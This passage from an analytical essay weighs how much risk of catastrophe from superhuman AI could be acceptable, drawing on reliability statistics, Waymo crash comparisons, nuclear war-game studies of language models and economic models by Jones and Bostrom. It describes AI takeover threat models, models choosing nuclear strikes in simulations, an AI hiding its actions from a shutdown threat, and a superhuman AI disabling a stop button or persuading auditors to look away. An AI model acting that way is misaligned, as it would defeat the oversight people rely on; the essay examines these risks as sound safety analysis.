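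A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious mistake isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many mistakes never lead to a retraction. Experts make serious mistakes even when they know the stakes are high. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. Long arguments also have more steps that could be wrong. The argument in a key safety paper for the RHIC collider needed about 30 steps, and a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each would make the chance of at least one error about 0.3 percent.

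The 1 percent figure is much harder to defend. If the safety argument fails, people return to what they would have believed about the AI without it. Someone who would then put the risk at 10 percent gets a total of one in 10,000. Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99.99 percent, would get about one in 1,000.

Any argument for a very low figure could be wrong, but Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If each of two arguments has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong only one time in a million. With the same 1 percent risk when both fail, the total risk falls to about 1.1 in 100 million, close to Russell's limit.

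The gain depends heavily on that independence. If there is a one-in-10,000 chance that a single mistake defeats both arguments, the total can't fall below about one in a million. For a superhuman AI, the most worrying shared mistake is probably assuming that it will behave in use as it did while people were collecting the evidence. That mistake could defeat both an argument from its test results and one from its own account of its aims, but an argument that it had no physical means of causing a catastrophe might survive.

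Ord and colleagues also consider whether their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They answer that, with no plausible mechanism either way, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to end the world as dropping it, so the risks cancel out, as in Hiller and Hasan's reply to the mugger. That answer is harder to use for superhuman AI, because people have described plausible ways it could cause a catastrophe.

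### What follows if nobody can show the rate

A superhuman AI might be perfectly safe even if its makers couldn't prove it, so a lack of evidence that its rate of catastrophe is low doesn't show that the rate is high. The lack of evidence is a reason to reject any nonzero rate given what is known now, but not to rule out accepting one later.

One approach is to depend less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidance that barred anyone from assuming safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed more safety had to add separate protection. But for a superhuman AI, that protection would have to keep working even if the AI tried to defeat it.

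Another way is to look for evidence that the system never fails. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that proofs and careful design are evidence of this kind, and that they don't establish any particular nonzero rate. Similarly, if researchers learned to read an AI's aims reliably, they could become more confident that it was safe without running billions of trials. A proof would still leave some doubt, because it applies to a formal description that may not match the system or the world it works in.

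A limit of zero is even harder to check than a low one, because testing could never show that an AI met it. After n trials without a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence bound on the catastrophe rate is about 3/n, which never reaches zero.

Defenders of a nonzero limit can reply that nobody certifies human officials to such figures. A missile officer who correctly judged 300 simulated alarms would have shown only an error rate below one in 100. Showing a rate below one in a billion would take about three billion trial decisions, which no president has made. Aviation regulators don't require a numerical failure rate for software either. They ask developers to follow good practice because they cannot confirm a one-in-a-billion rate. Levy and Perl report that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure of software certified under these rules. That record excludes cases where software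 followed a bad specification, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

The reply is right that people often accept a risk without a certified figure. This argument is strongest for jobs that people already do badly. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of surgery, where a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk. If surgeons made a certain serious mistake in one of every 1,000 operations, about 3,000 robot operations without that mistake would show that the robot's rate was lower.

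No such comparison is available for catastrophes, because the human rate is also unknown. Barrett and colleagues estimated the chance of a nuclear war started by a false alarm at between 0.02 and 7 percent a year. If the lower figure is correct, an AI that met the upper one could be 350 times as dangerous as people. The fact that presidents take office without a certificate also isn't evidence that an AI's rate is low. People can judge a president partly from long experience with other humans, but they have no such experience with superhuman AI.

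## Whether humans are a fair standard for superhuman AI

Suppose surgeons make a certain serious mistake in one of every 1,000 operations, and the surgical robot makes it half as often. If a hospital refuses the robot because it isn't perfect and keeps its surgeons, about five more patients in every 10,000 will suffer from the mistake.

Defenders of a nonzero limit make a similar argument about superhuman AI. They argue that refusing to use it would leave the most dangerous decisions to humans, who have come close to disaster before. They would judge an AI against the human baseline, the rate at which people or human institutions in a comparable role cause the same harm.

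Some regulators already use a rule like this for machines. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle in European transport regulation called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. A railway has to prove that passengers will be at least as safe with its new signals, not that the signals will never fail. A related rule allows a new risk if the operator has reduced other risks by at least as much, so signals that caused slightly more derailments might still pass if they prevented enough collisions.

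### Self-driving cars

The comparison with people works well for driving. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared the taxis' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The IIHS is independent of Waymo.

The researchers first had to make the two crash records comparable. Companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, while human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers read the accounts of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22 percent.

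Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers, and their injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The overall crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles.

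Without the adjustment, Waymo's driverless cars would have looked more dangerous than people. The 68 percent figure implies that people had about four police-reported crashes per million miles. The driverless cars would have had about seven if the researchers had counted every incident that Waymo reported.

Waymo's own peer-reviewed study supports the same conclusion. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles through January 2025. It found 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than among human drivers (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent), and no type of crash was significantly more common. Newer company figures, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), cover more than 220 million miles and show 94 percent fewer crashes with serious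 or fatal injuries.

More than 36,000 people die on American roads each year. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained in its *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026) that people expect self-driving cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" this record. He wants the standard to be "progress, not perfection". If self-driving cars could halve the deaths, waiting for a perfect car would mean about 18,000 avoidable deaths each year.

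Even for driving, the comparison with humans is weakest for the worst outcomes. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in their data, which covered 50 million miles. But at the US average of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause only about half a death over that distance. By the rule of three, showing a death rate below the human average would take about 275 million miles without a death. The results also may not apply everywhere, since the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

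### Conditions for a fair comparison

The driving comparison is fair because it roughly meets five conditions:

- **Same power.** The AI's worst mistake can do no more harm than a person's.
- **Same exposure.** The AI and the person face equally many dangerous occasions, or the comparison allows for the difference.
- **Same checks.** Other people and devices are as likely to catch the AI's mistakes as the person's.
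- **Replacement.** Using the AI removes the human risk instead of adding to it.
- **A known record.** Someone has measured both rates.

Human drivers are a fair standard for driverless taxis because the comparison meets four conditions, all of which are hard to meet for superhuman AI. A taxi without a driver can do about as much damage as one with a driver. Researchers compare crashes per mile on similar streets, where other drivers can brake to avoid either kind of car. Most driverless rides probably replace a ride with a human driver, though cheap taxis may also lead people to travel more. Both kinds of driver have long records.

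The comparison with humans fails most clearly on power. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith remarks that no person alive today could take over the world without other people's cooperation. Even a president who orders a nuclear attack needs officers to carry it out. If a coup needs 20 officers and each independently has an 80 percent chance of joining, the chance that all 20 join is about 1 percent. This protection would not exist against an AI that could take over alone.

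The human baseline does little to justify tolerating a risk that an AI takes permanent control of humanity. No person has ever done this, and none could do it alone, so the baseline for a single person is practically zero. An AI "at least as good" as a person would need a rate very close to zero. The baseline is higher for mass death, which a few national leaders could cause by starting a nuclear war.

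Groups of people are a closer match to superhuman AI than individuals are. Carlsmith suggests that some groups may already be able to take over, at least within a single country, and in many countries the army could overthrow the government. He asks how much of our comfort with such groups depends on their good motives, how much depends on other factors, and whether those other factors would also apply to AI. Soldiers disagree about who should rule, have trouble plotting in secret, and need civilians to grow their food. A group of superhuman AIs might have none of these problems. If such obstacles are the main reason coups are rare, their rarity is poor evidence that AIs with equally good motives would be safe.

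Humans and AIs also differ in how often they face dangerous decisions. A president may go a full term without facing a real decision about nuclear war, while a widely used AI might face thousands of dangerous decisions a year. It would therefore be fairer to compare everything the AI does in a year with everything the officials it replaces do in a year.

Comparing an AI with people can give the opposite result if the comparison ignores the checks on those people. An AI that mistakes one false alarm in 1,000 for a real attack makes this error a tenth as often as an officer who mistakes one in 100. But if two such officers must agree before a launch, and their errors are independent, both will make the mistake in one false alarm out of 10,000. Replacing the pair with the AI would therefore make a mistaken launch ten times more likely.

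Replacement matters because a superhuman AI would not automatically take nuclear weapons out of human control. Hellman estimates a 1 percent chance per year that nuclear deterrence fails. If an AI half as dangerous adds a 0.5 percent chance per year of causing its own catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 50 years rises from about 39 to 53 percent. People would be in more danger with the AI than without it, even though it is safer than they are. That could change if the AI also made nuclear war less likely, but its supporters would have to show that separately.

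Estimates of how often humans would start a nuclear war by accident differ by a factor of hundreds, and superhuman AI has no track record.

A baseline can also shift over time. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers compare a new model's risk with baselines such as human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. The group warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk grows unnoticed. If a company accepted any model that was at most 10 percent riskier than its last one, the risk could be 2.6 times as high after ten releases. Human performance is a steadier standard if researchers measure it before people start relying on AI for the same work.

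### Which humans to compare with

The average person is often the wrong comparison. Suppose a tenth of drivers cause half of all crashes, and everyone drives the same distance. The other drivers then crash 44 percent less often than average. A self-driving car that crashed 40 percent less often than average would make the roads safer if it replaced drivers at random, but a careful driver would be slightly safer driving themselves.

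Waymo's safety advantage over humans seems to depend little on which drivers it is compared with. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than people driving new cars with modern safety equipment.

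The choice of which humans to compare an AI with could matter much more for catastrophic decisions than for ordinary ones. The military screens the people who handle nuclear weapons, so they are already more reliable than the average citizen. The best official is better still, but an institution can't fill every post with its best person. An AI that replaces a whole chain of command should have to be as reliable as the whole chain, including the checks its members place on each other.

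Defenders of AI could answer that institutions look safe only because they give each person so little power, and that an AI should be compared with a person who has as much power as it does. Nobody has ever had the power of a superhuman AI. The nearest cases are rulers with few checks on them, some of whom, such as Stalin and Mao, caused millions of deaths. The human rate of catastrophe could therefore be very high by this comparison. If one person in ten would cause a catastrophe with that much power, an AI with a one-in-20 chance of doing so would be half as likely as a person to cause one, but still far too dangerous to use. People have mostly dealt with this danger by refusing to give anyone that much power.

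In 2018, Yudkowsky called Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman "reasonably aligned" and wrote that he was pretty much okay with somebody giving them "the keys to the universe", which he expected them to hand back later. Someone who repeated this to many people found that they commonly thought either that it was perfectly obvious or that Yudkowsky wasn't cynical enough, because absolute power corrupts absolutely.

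If power does corrupt, behaving well without it is weak evidence of how a person would behave with it. Developers have the same problem when they try to predict a superhuman AI's behavior from tests of weaker ones. Yudkowsky's remark was also about two particular people, so it is little guide to what a typical person would do. And he expected them to give the power back. If they kept it forever, humanity would lose control of its future even if they ruled kindly.

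The person who collected these reactions thought developers who could build virtual humans might do better than nature. They could probably leave out envy and the drive for status, and they could copy many different people instead of one. But developers who could do that would already have solved much of the problem of giving an AI safe aims.

### War games with experts and AI models

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) had 214 national security experts and three OpenAI models advise an American president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. The experts, in 48 teams, first set rules for using a new AI-controlled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused casualties on Chinese militia boats, and the teams had to choose a response to China's reaction. The models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, played the same game separately, writing out a discussion among imaginary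 experts before choosing.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine. Among teams that had taken calming steps in the first round, about 65 percent of expert teams acted aggressively in the second, compared with 73 to 86 percent for the three models, though the margins of error were wide.

The models were poor at imitating different kinds of people. Their imaginary experts rarely disagreed, even when instructed to argue. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the actions the models chose.

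This experiment compared the models with human experts, but it can't show which were safer. The researchers designed the game to have no best action, so a model that copied the experts perfectly would have copied their mistakes too. The game also had no nuclear options, and the models are now old.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in a more dangerous setting. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

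At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. A model chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action that a random accident built into the game turned into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing.

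The models' restraint also depended on the setting. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons only 17 percent of the time. When a deadline meant it would soon lose, it used them in every game.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so these results make the models look much more reckless than people. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. But he acknowledges that the human record is short and may reflect survivorship bias.

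No people played the same game, so a proper comparison is not possible. The game's rules rewarded aggression, since the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory. People might also have used nuclear weapons often, knowing that nobody would really die. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every pattern with confidence.

Two other studies suggest that a model may have no single rate to compare with a human one. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenseless rival. In one version, the country was already winning easily, so a nuclear attack was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched one in 40 percent of runs in English but in none in Japanese. The rate rose to 93 percent when the English instructions told the model to write out its reasoning in English,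 and was 37 percent when they told it to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, in thousands of variations. In the crisis and war scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, depending on the model. When the researchers asked a model the same question five times, with the options in random order, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases.

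People are inconsistent too, and wording affects their answers. But anyone who claims that a model is safer than an official has to specify the conditions and test both under them. Of these four studies, only the one by Lamparth and colleagues tested people. None of the models was superhuman, so the studies are better evidence of how hard the comparison is than of its likely result.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. For now, a model is therefore more likely to advise a leader than to replace one. Its advice could correct the leader's mistakes or add new ones, and the relevant comparison is between leaders with and without that advice.

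### Punishment, responsibility and shared motives

Even if an AI and an official had exactly the same catastrophe rate, people might reasonably prefer the official.

An official who abuses power may lose a job, go to prison or die in the war that follows. Fear of these outcomes already helps keep the measured human rate of catastrophe low, so counting it again as a separate advantage for humans would be a mistake. But people can also use this fear to lower the rate further, for example with harsher penalties. It is less clear what would deter an AI. The threat of shutdown might make it behave, or might only give it a reason to hide what it was doing.

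People also want someone to answer for a disaster. After a fatal crash, a court can question the driver and assign blame. When a self-driving car is at fault, its maker must answer instead, and the public can react harshly. Teoh and colleagues recall two crashes that shut down entire programs: in 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and later a car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Human drivers kill about 100 Americans a day, yet nobody proposes to ban human driving.

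There is a good reason to react more strongly to a machine's crash than to a human's, though Adkins warns against overreacting to isolated incidents. If a self-driving car kills someone, every car with the same software may have the same fault, whereas a death caused by one drunk driver is almost no evidence about other drivers.

Responsibility matters less for extinction, since nobody would be left to demand an explanation, but it matters a great deal for the loss of human control. Voters can remove a president who makes bad decisions, and even a dictator eventually dies. People might have no way to remove an AI that had taken control, and it wouldn't die of old age.

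The most important difference may be that humans share motives that an AI might lack. People who do terrible things usually still need other people. A conqueror wants subjects and a thief needs someone to rob, so even very selfish people rarely have a reason to kill everyone. An AI with unsafe aims might have no use for people once machines could do their work. It could therefore be much more dangerous than a person even if it failed just as rarely, because its failures would be worse.

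Some of the differences favor AI. IIHS's president, David Harkey, notes that human drivers can be impaired, drowsy, or lose concentration. An AI doesn't get drunk, and it has no career to protect. In some jobs, removing these causes of error could save many lives. But an AI could also make errors that people never make, and a record of human failures is little help in predicting those.

### Treating an AI like an insider

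Another way to compare AI with people doesn't require knowing the human error rate. *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive wants companies to treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or come under someone else's control. He argued that an authorized person should always be able to stop the model mid-task.

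A bank limits how much one treasurer can transfer, requires a second signature for large sums and keeps records that an auditor can check. It doesn't estimate how often its treasurers steal and then decide whether that rate is acceptable. Nadella's proposal would likewise use the safeguards that institutions have developed for people, but it would not entitle an AI to fail as often as people do.

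Human institutions depend heavily on checks for their safety, so a better lesson to draw from them is to put checks on AI. Restricting what a model can access also gives it fewer opportunities to cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims. A company could start restricting access today, before the dispute over acceptable rates of catastrophe is settled.

Safeguards against insiders generally assume that the insider isn't much more capable than the people watching. A superhuman AI might be able to rewrite a bank's software overnight and persuade every auditor to look away, neither of which a human treasurer can do. A stop button helps only if someone notices the danger in time and the AI can't disable the button or talk the person out of pressing it. As AI becomes more capable, evidence that a safeguard works against people would become less relevant, and developers would have to show that each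 one still works against the AI.

### How far the human baseline can settle the matter

The human baseline is useful because it shows that life without superhuman AI isn't safe either. Someone who rejects an AI because of a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe also has to consider the catastrophes people might cause without it. But the comparison doesn't establish that using the AI would be safer.

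The human rate of catastrophe also serves as a minimum standard. If an AI would cause more catastrophes than the people it would replace, that is a reason to leave the job to them. The AI has to be compared with the whole institution it would replace, because a tired officer working alone would be too easy to beat. Even this modest test may be impossible to apply where the human rate is unknown, as it is for nuclear war.

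Doing better than people is sometimes enough. If self-driving cars crash less often than the human drivers they replace in the same conditions, it makes little sense to keep them off the road until they never crash. Society survives its present rate of car crashes and can keep improving the cars.

That reasoning doesn't carry over to superhuman AI. Hellman thinks the human rate of nuclear catastrophe is about a million times too high, so an AI that merely matched it would be just as unacceptable by his standard. An AI ten times safer than his estimate for people would still have about a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within a century. People would need a limit on the AI's own risk to decide whether that was acceptable, and measuring how dangerous people are would not give them one.

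## How large a risk the benefits and the alternatives could justify

People who would accept some risk from superhuman AI disagree widely about how much. Russell would allow a one-in-100-million chance of extinction per year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) describes assumptions under which people alive today would gain from an AI that had an almost 97 percent chance of killing them all.

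Under the formula G / (G + L), the acceptable risk depends on how the gain from a working AI (G) compares with the loss from a failed one (L). Bostrom weighs the risk against much longer lives for everyone now living. Russell's limit matches the natural risk from asteroids, regardless of AI's possible benefits. To calculate a number from the formula, someone has to measure wealth, years of life and extinction in the same unit and decide what would happen if nobody used the AI.

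### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The best-known attempt to work out how large a risk the benefits could justify is *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, which became a journal article, *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Jones imagined an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone, and asked how long people should run it.

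Jones uses what Americans will pay for safety to value a year of life at about $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. A 1 percent chance of losing every future year is therefore as bad as giving up 6 percent of consumption in each of them. Running the AI for a year carries that risk but adds 10 percent to consumption, so people should run it. If the AI were twice as dangerous, the risk would be as bad as giving up 12 percent, and they should never switch it on.

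As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the 1 percent risk then costs as much as the growth brings in. How soon they reach that point depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value:

- If each doubling of consumption adds as much well-being as the one before, people should run the AI for 40 years. Their consumption grows 55-fold, and they accept a 33 percent chance of extinction along the way.
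- If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, they should stop after 4.5 years, with 57 percent more consumption and a total risk of 4 percent.
- If each doubling adds a quarter as much, they should stop after 2.4 years, with 27 percent more consumption and a total risk of 2 percent.

Jones says he made up the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent for illustration. His second model doesn't need them. In it, people face a single risk when they switch on the AI, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year if everyone survives the start. The highest acceptable risk is one minus the ratio of the value of the future without AI to the value of the future with it.

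In the middle case, each doubling of consumption adds half as much well-being as the last. In the model's units, the future is worth 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, so the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent. Even if AI provided infinite consumption at once, the future would be worth only 350, and the highest acceptable risk would be 7.1 percent. The gain is limited because, under these assumptions, the average American already has six-sevenths of the well-being that consumption could ever provide.

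Longer lives make a much bigger difference. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average and not 100, the future would be worth 458 and the acceptable risk would rise to 29 percent. Jones gives these limits:

| Well-being added by each doubling of consumption | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
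|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the same as the last | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Half as much | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The lowest and highest limits in the table differ by a factor of 50, although Jones changed only what AI provides and how people value consumption. He finds the top row's results unappealing and points out that many economists prefer the kind of assumption used in the lower two rows.

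The weight people give to the future can also raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls toward zero as people come to value distant years as much as near ones, because an endless future is at stake and riches add only a finite amount to it. A limit of zero can therefore follow without assuming at the start that extinction is infinitely bad. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk in one of Jones's examples rises above 90 percent, because every later generation would also live longer.

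That second result assumes that only AI could ever lengthen lives so much. If ordinary medicine would do the same in a century, AI would only bring the benefit forward by 100 years, and someone who valued the distant future wouldn't risk all of it to save that time.

Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of people. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, but many people think extinction is worse, and he acknowledges that their view could lead to lower limits on risk. His model also leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer. Tom Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, worked on versions that allow for a pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code. With the error corrected, pausing was best in some cases where he had first found no reason to pause.

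### What lowering the risk is worth

An AI that passes Jones's test could still be too dangerous to use. If a 1 percent risk is acceptable but people could cut it to half a percent at a reasonable cost, they should do that first, much as British safety regulators require.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimated how much it would be reasonable to spend on reducing the risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. By that standard, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the $85,000 or so that the American economy produces per person in a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of them.

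In his main case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone about ten years from now. Safety spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, people should spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade, or about $13,400 a year for each American, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent.

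Nobody knows how much spending on safety would reduce the risk, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values. The best amount to spend on safety averaged 8.1 percent of output. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs but zero in a third of them, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. These figures ignore future generations. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the best amount in the main case rises to 29.5 percent.

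The risk from using an AI can be below the highest tolerable level and still justify enormous spending to reduce it. A developer who cites Jones's first paper to defend a 1 percent risk would also have to explain why nobody had done the safety work that his second paper supports.

### Bostrom on the deaths from delay

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and he thinks the comparison to Russian roulette is misleading. Everyone alive today will die of something, and about 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse aging.

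His simplest model counts only years of life for people now living, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, accidents and the few remaining diseases would still kill people, but life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Using the AI increases average remaining life if the chance of surviving it, times 1,400, exceeds 40, so people should accept any risk below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33 percent.

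This compares using AI now with never using it. Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. In the forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delays include these:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
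| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

If safety research lowers the risk by 10 percent a year, a risk of 5 percent drops by half a percentage point, to 4.5 percent, after one year. In Bostrom's model, 2.5 percent of people die of other causes during that year, so waiting isn't worth it. If safety research halves the risk every year, a short wait saves more lives than are lost during it.

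The 2.5 percent annual death rate strongly affects these answers, and it is probably too high for short delays. Bostrom derives it from 40 years of remaining life by treating a child and a 90-year-old as equally likely to die this year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. At that rate, the best delay for a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year grows from eight months to about 11 years. The true best delay would be somewhat shorter, because the people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged.

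Longer delays look better in most cases if people care less about years in the distant future, or if life beyond 70 adds little value, a view Bostrom rejects. He also expects researchers to learn the most about safety once they can study a finished system directly. He therefore favors an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full use.

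He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Work might move to less careful countries or to secret military projects. If computer chips kept improving in the meantime, AI might also advance in a sudden leap when the pause ended.

### Future generations and consent

Bostrom's earlier work on existential risk supports the opposite conclusion, because in it he counts the 10 quadrillion or more people who might live later. Someone who counts those lives fully would wait for even a tiny gain in safety.

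The 2026 paper deliberately leaves out future generations, and Bostrom says a full answer would have to consider them. In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a writer who appears to be Bostrom declined to argue that counting only existing people is correct. This did not reassure the mathematician Olle Häggström, who in *Full speed ahead!* holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, since policymakers may act on it before anyone publishes the other half.

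Readers of the forum copy argued about whether ordinary people care about future generations. One said a politician would surely regard universal infertility as a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive lived happily. Another replied that birth rates are falling and that political debate is mostly about the living. That reader also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked about human extinction in the simplest way did not find it uniquely bad.

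In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that giving full weight to future people would require governments to reduce the risk of extinction even when this demanded extreme sacrifices from people now alive, and that no democracy could adopt such a policy. They would rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

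Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. A patient can refuse risky surgery, but individuals could not opt out of the risk from a superintelligence, because it would affect everyone at once. Bostrom's comparison could show that taking the risk would be good for the average person, but imposing it would still require people's consent.

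### Five percent now or 1 percent in ten years

Suppose a government can use a superhuman AI today with a 5 percent chance that it kills everyone, or wait ten years while safety research brings the chance down to 1 percent. With a world population of eight billion, waiting cuts the AI's expected death toll from 400 million to 80 million.

If the government waits, people will die in the meantime whom AI would have saved. Let w be the share of people who die each year from causes that AI would have prevented. Someone alive today has a 95 percent chance of surviving if the government uses the AI now. If it waits ten years, the chance is 0.99 × (1 − w)^10. The two chances are equal when w is about 0.41 percent, or 33 million people a year.

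About 62 million people die each year, so waiting saves more lives if AI would prevent fewer than about half of all deaths over the decade. If AI would prevent all of them from the first day, the chance of surviving is 95 percent without the delay and about 92 percent with it, so the government should go ahead. If new treatments took years to test and reach patients, and AI prevented only a quarter of deaths on average, the chance of surviving with the delay would be about 97 percent.

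Counting lives gives a death at 90 the same weight as a death at 9, whereas counting years of life does not. People would lose about 40 years each on average in an extinction, so the 320 million expected deaths that waiting avoids amount to 12.8 billion years of life. If AI would prevent all 620 million ordinary deaths over the decade but give each of those people only ten more years, waiting would lose only 6.2 billion years, so the government should wait. If everyone who survived could live for 1,400 years, it should go ahead.

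These ordinary deaths matter much less to someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives. For that person, another cause of extinction that AI would have prevented could outweigh the fall from 5 to 1 percent, but only if its chance were more than 0.41 percent a year, or about 4 percent over the decade.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compared the danger of using AI with the danger of waiting. In the model, people should wait as long as safety improves faster, in proportion, than other dangers threaten them. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

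All of this assumes that nobody else uses a superhuman AI during the ten years. Suppose instead that a less careful competitor might use one that has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. If the competitor goes first with probability q, the risk from waiting is 0.2q + 0.01(1 − q), which exceeds 5 percent once q is above about 21 percent. The government would be safer using its own AI today, but only if doing so stopped the competitor. If the competitor would go ahead anyway, the government's AI would add its own 5 percent risk.

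A very dangerous AI can look like the safer choice if someone else would almost certainly cause a disaster otherwise. This is how Soares, in 2022, could call an AI safe even if it had nearly a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

A lasting halt that every country obeyed would reduce the risk from AI to almost nothing, but people would also give up its benefits. Jones's second model compares AI with such a halt. On his figures, a 5 percent risk is slightly too high if AI only makes people richer and each doubling of consumption adds half as much well-being as the last. The same risk is well within the acceptable limit if AI also halves the death rate.

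The same AI, with the same 5 percent risk, can therefore be the best choice available or a reckless one, depending on the alternatives. A developer who says the risk is worth taking is also making claims about competitors, treaties and the speed of safety research, and those claims need evidence as much as the 5 percent estimate does. Developers can also affect the alternatives, since a company that races ahead gives its competitors a reason to do the same.

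### Limits proposed for AI

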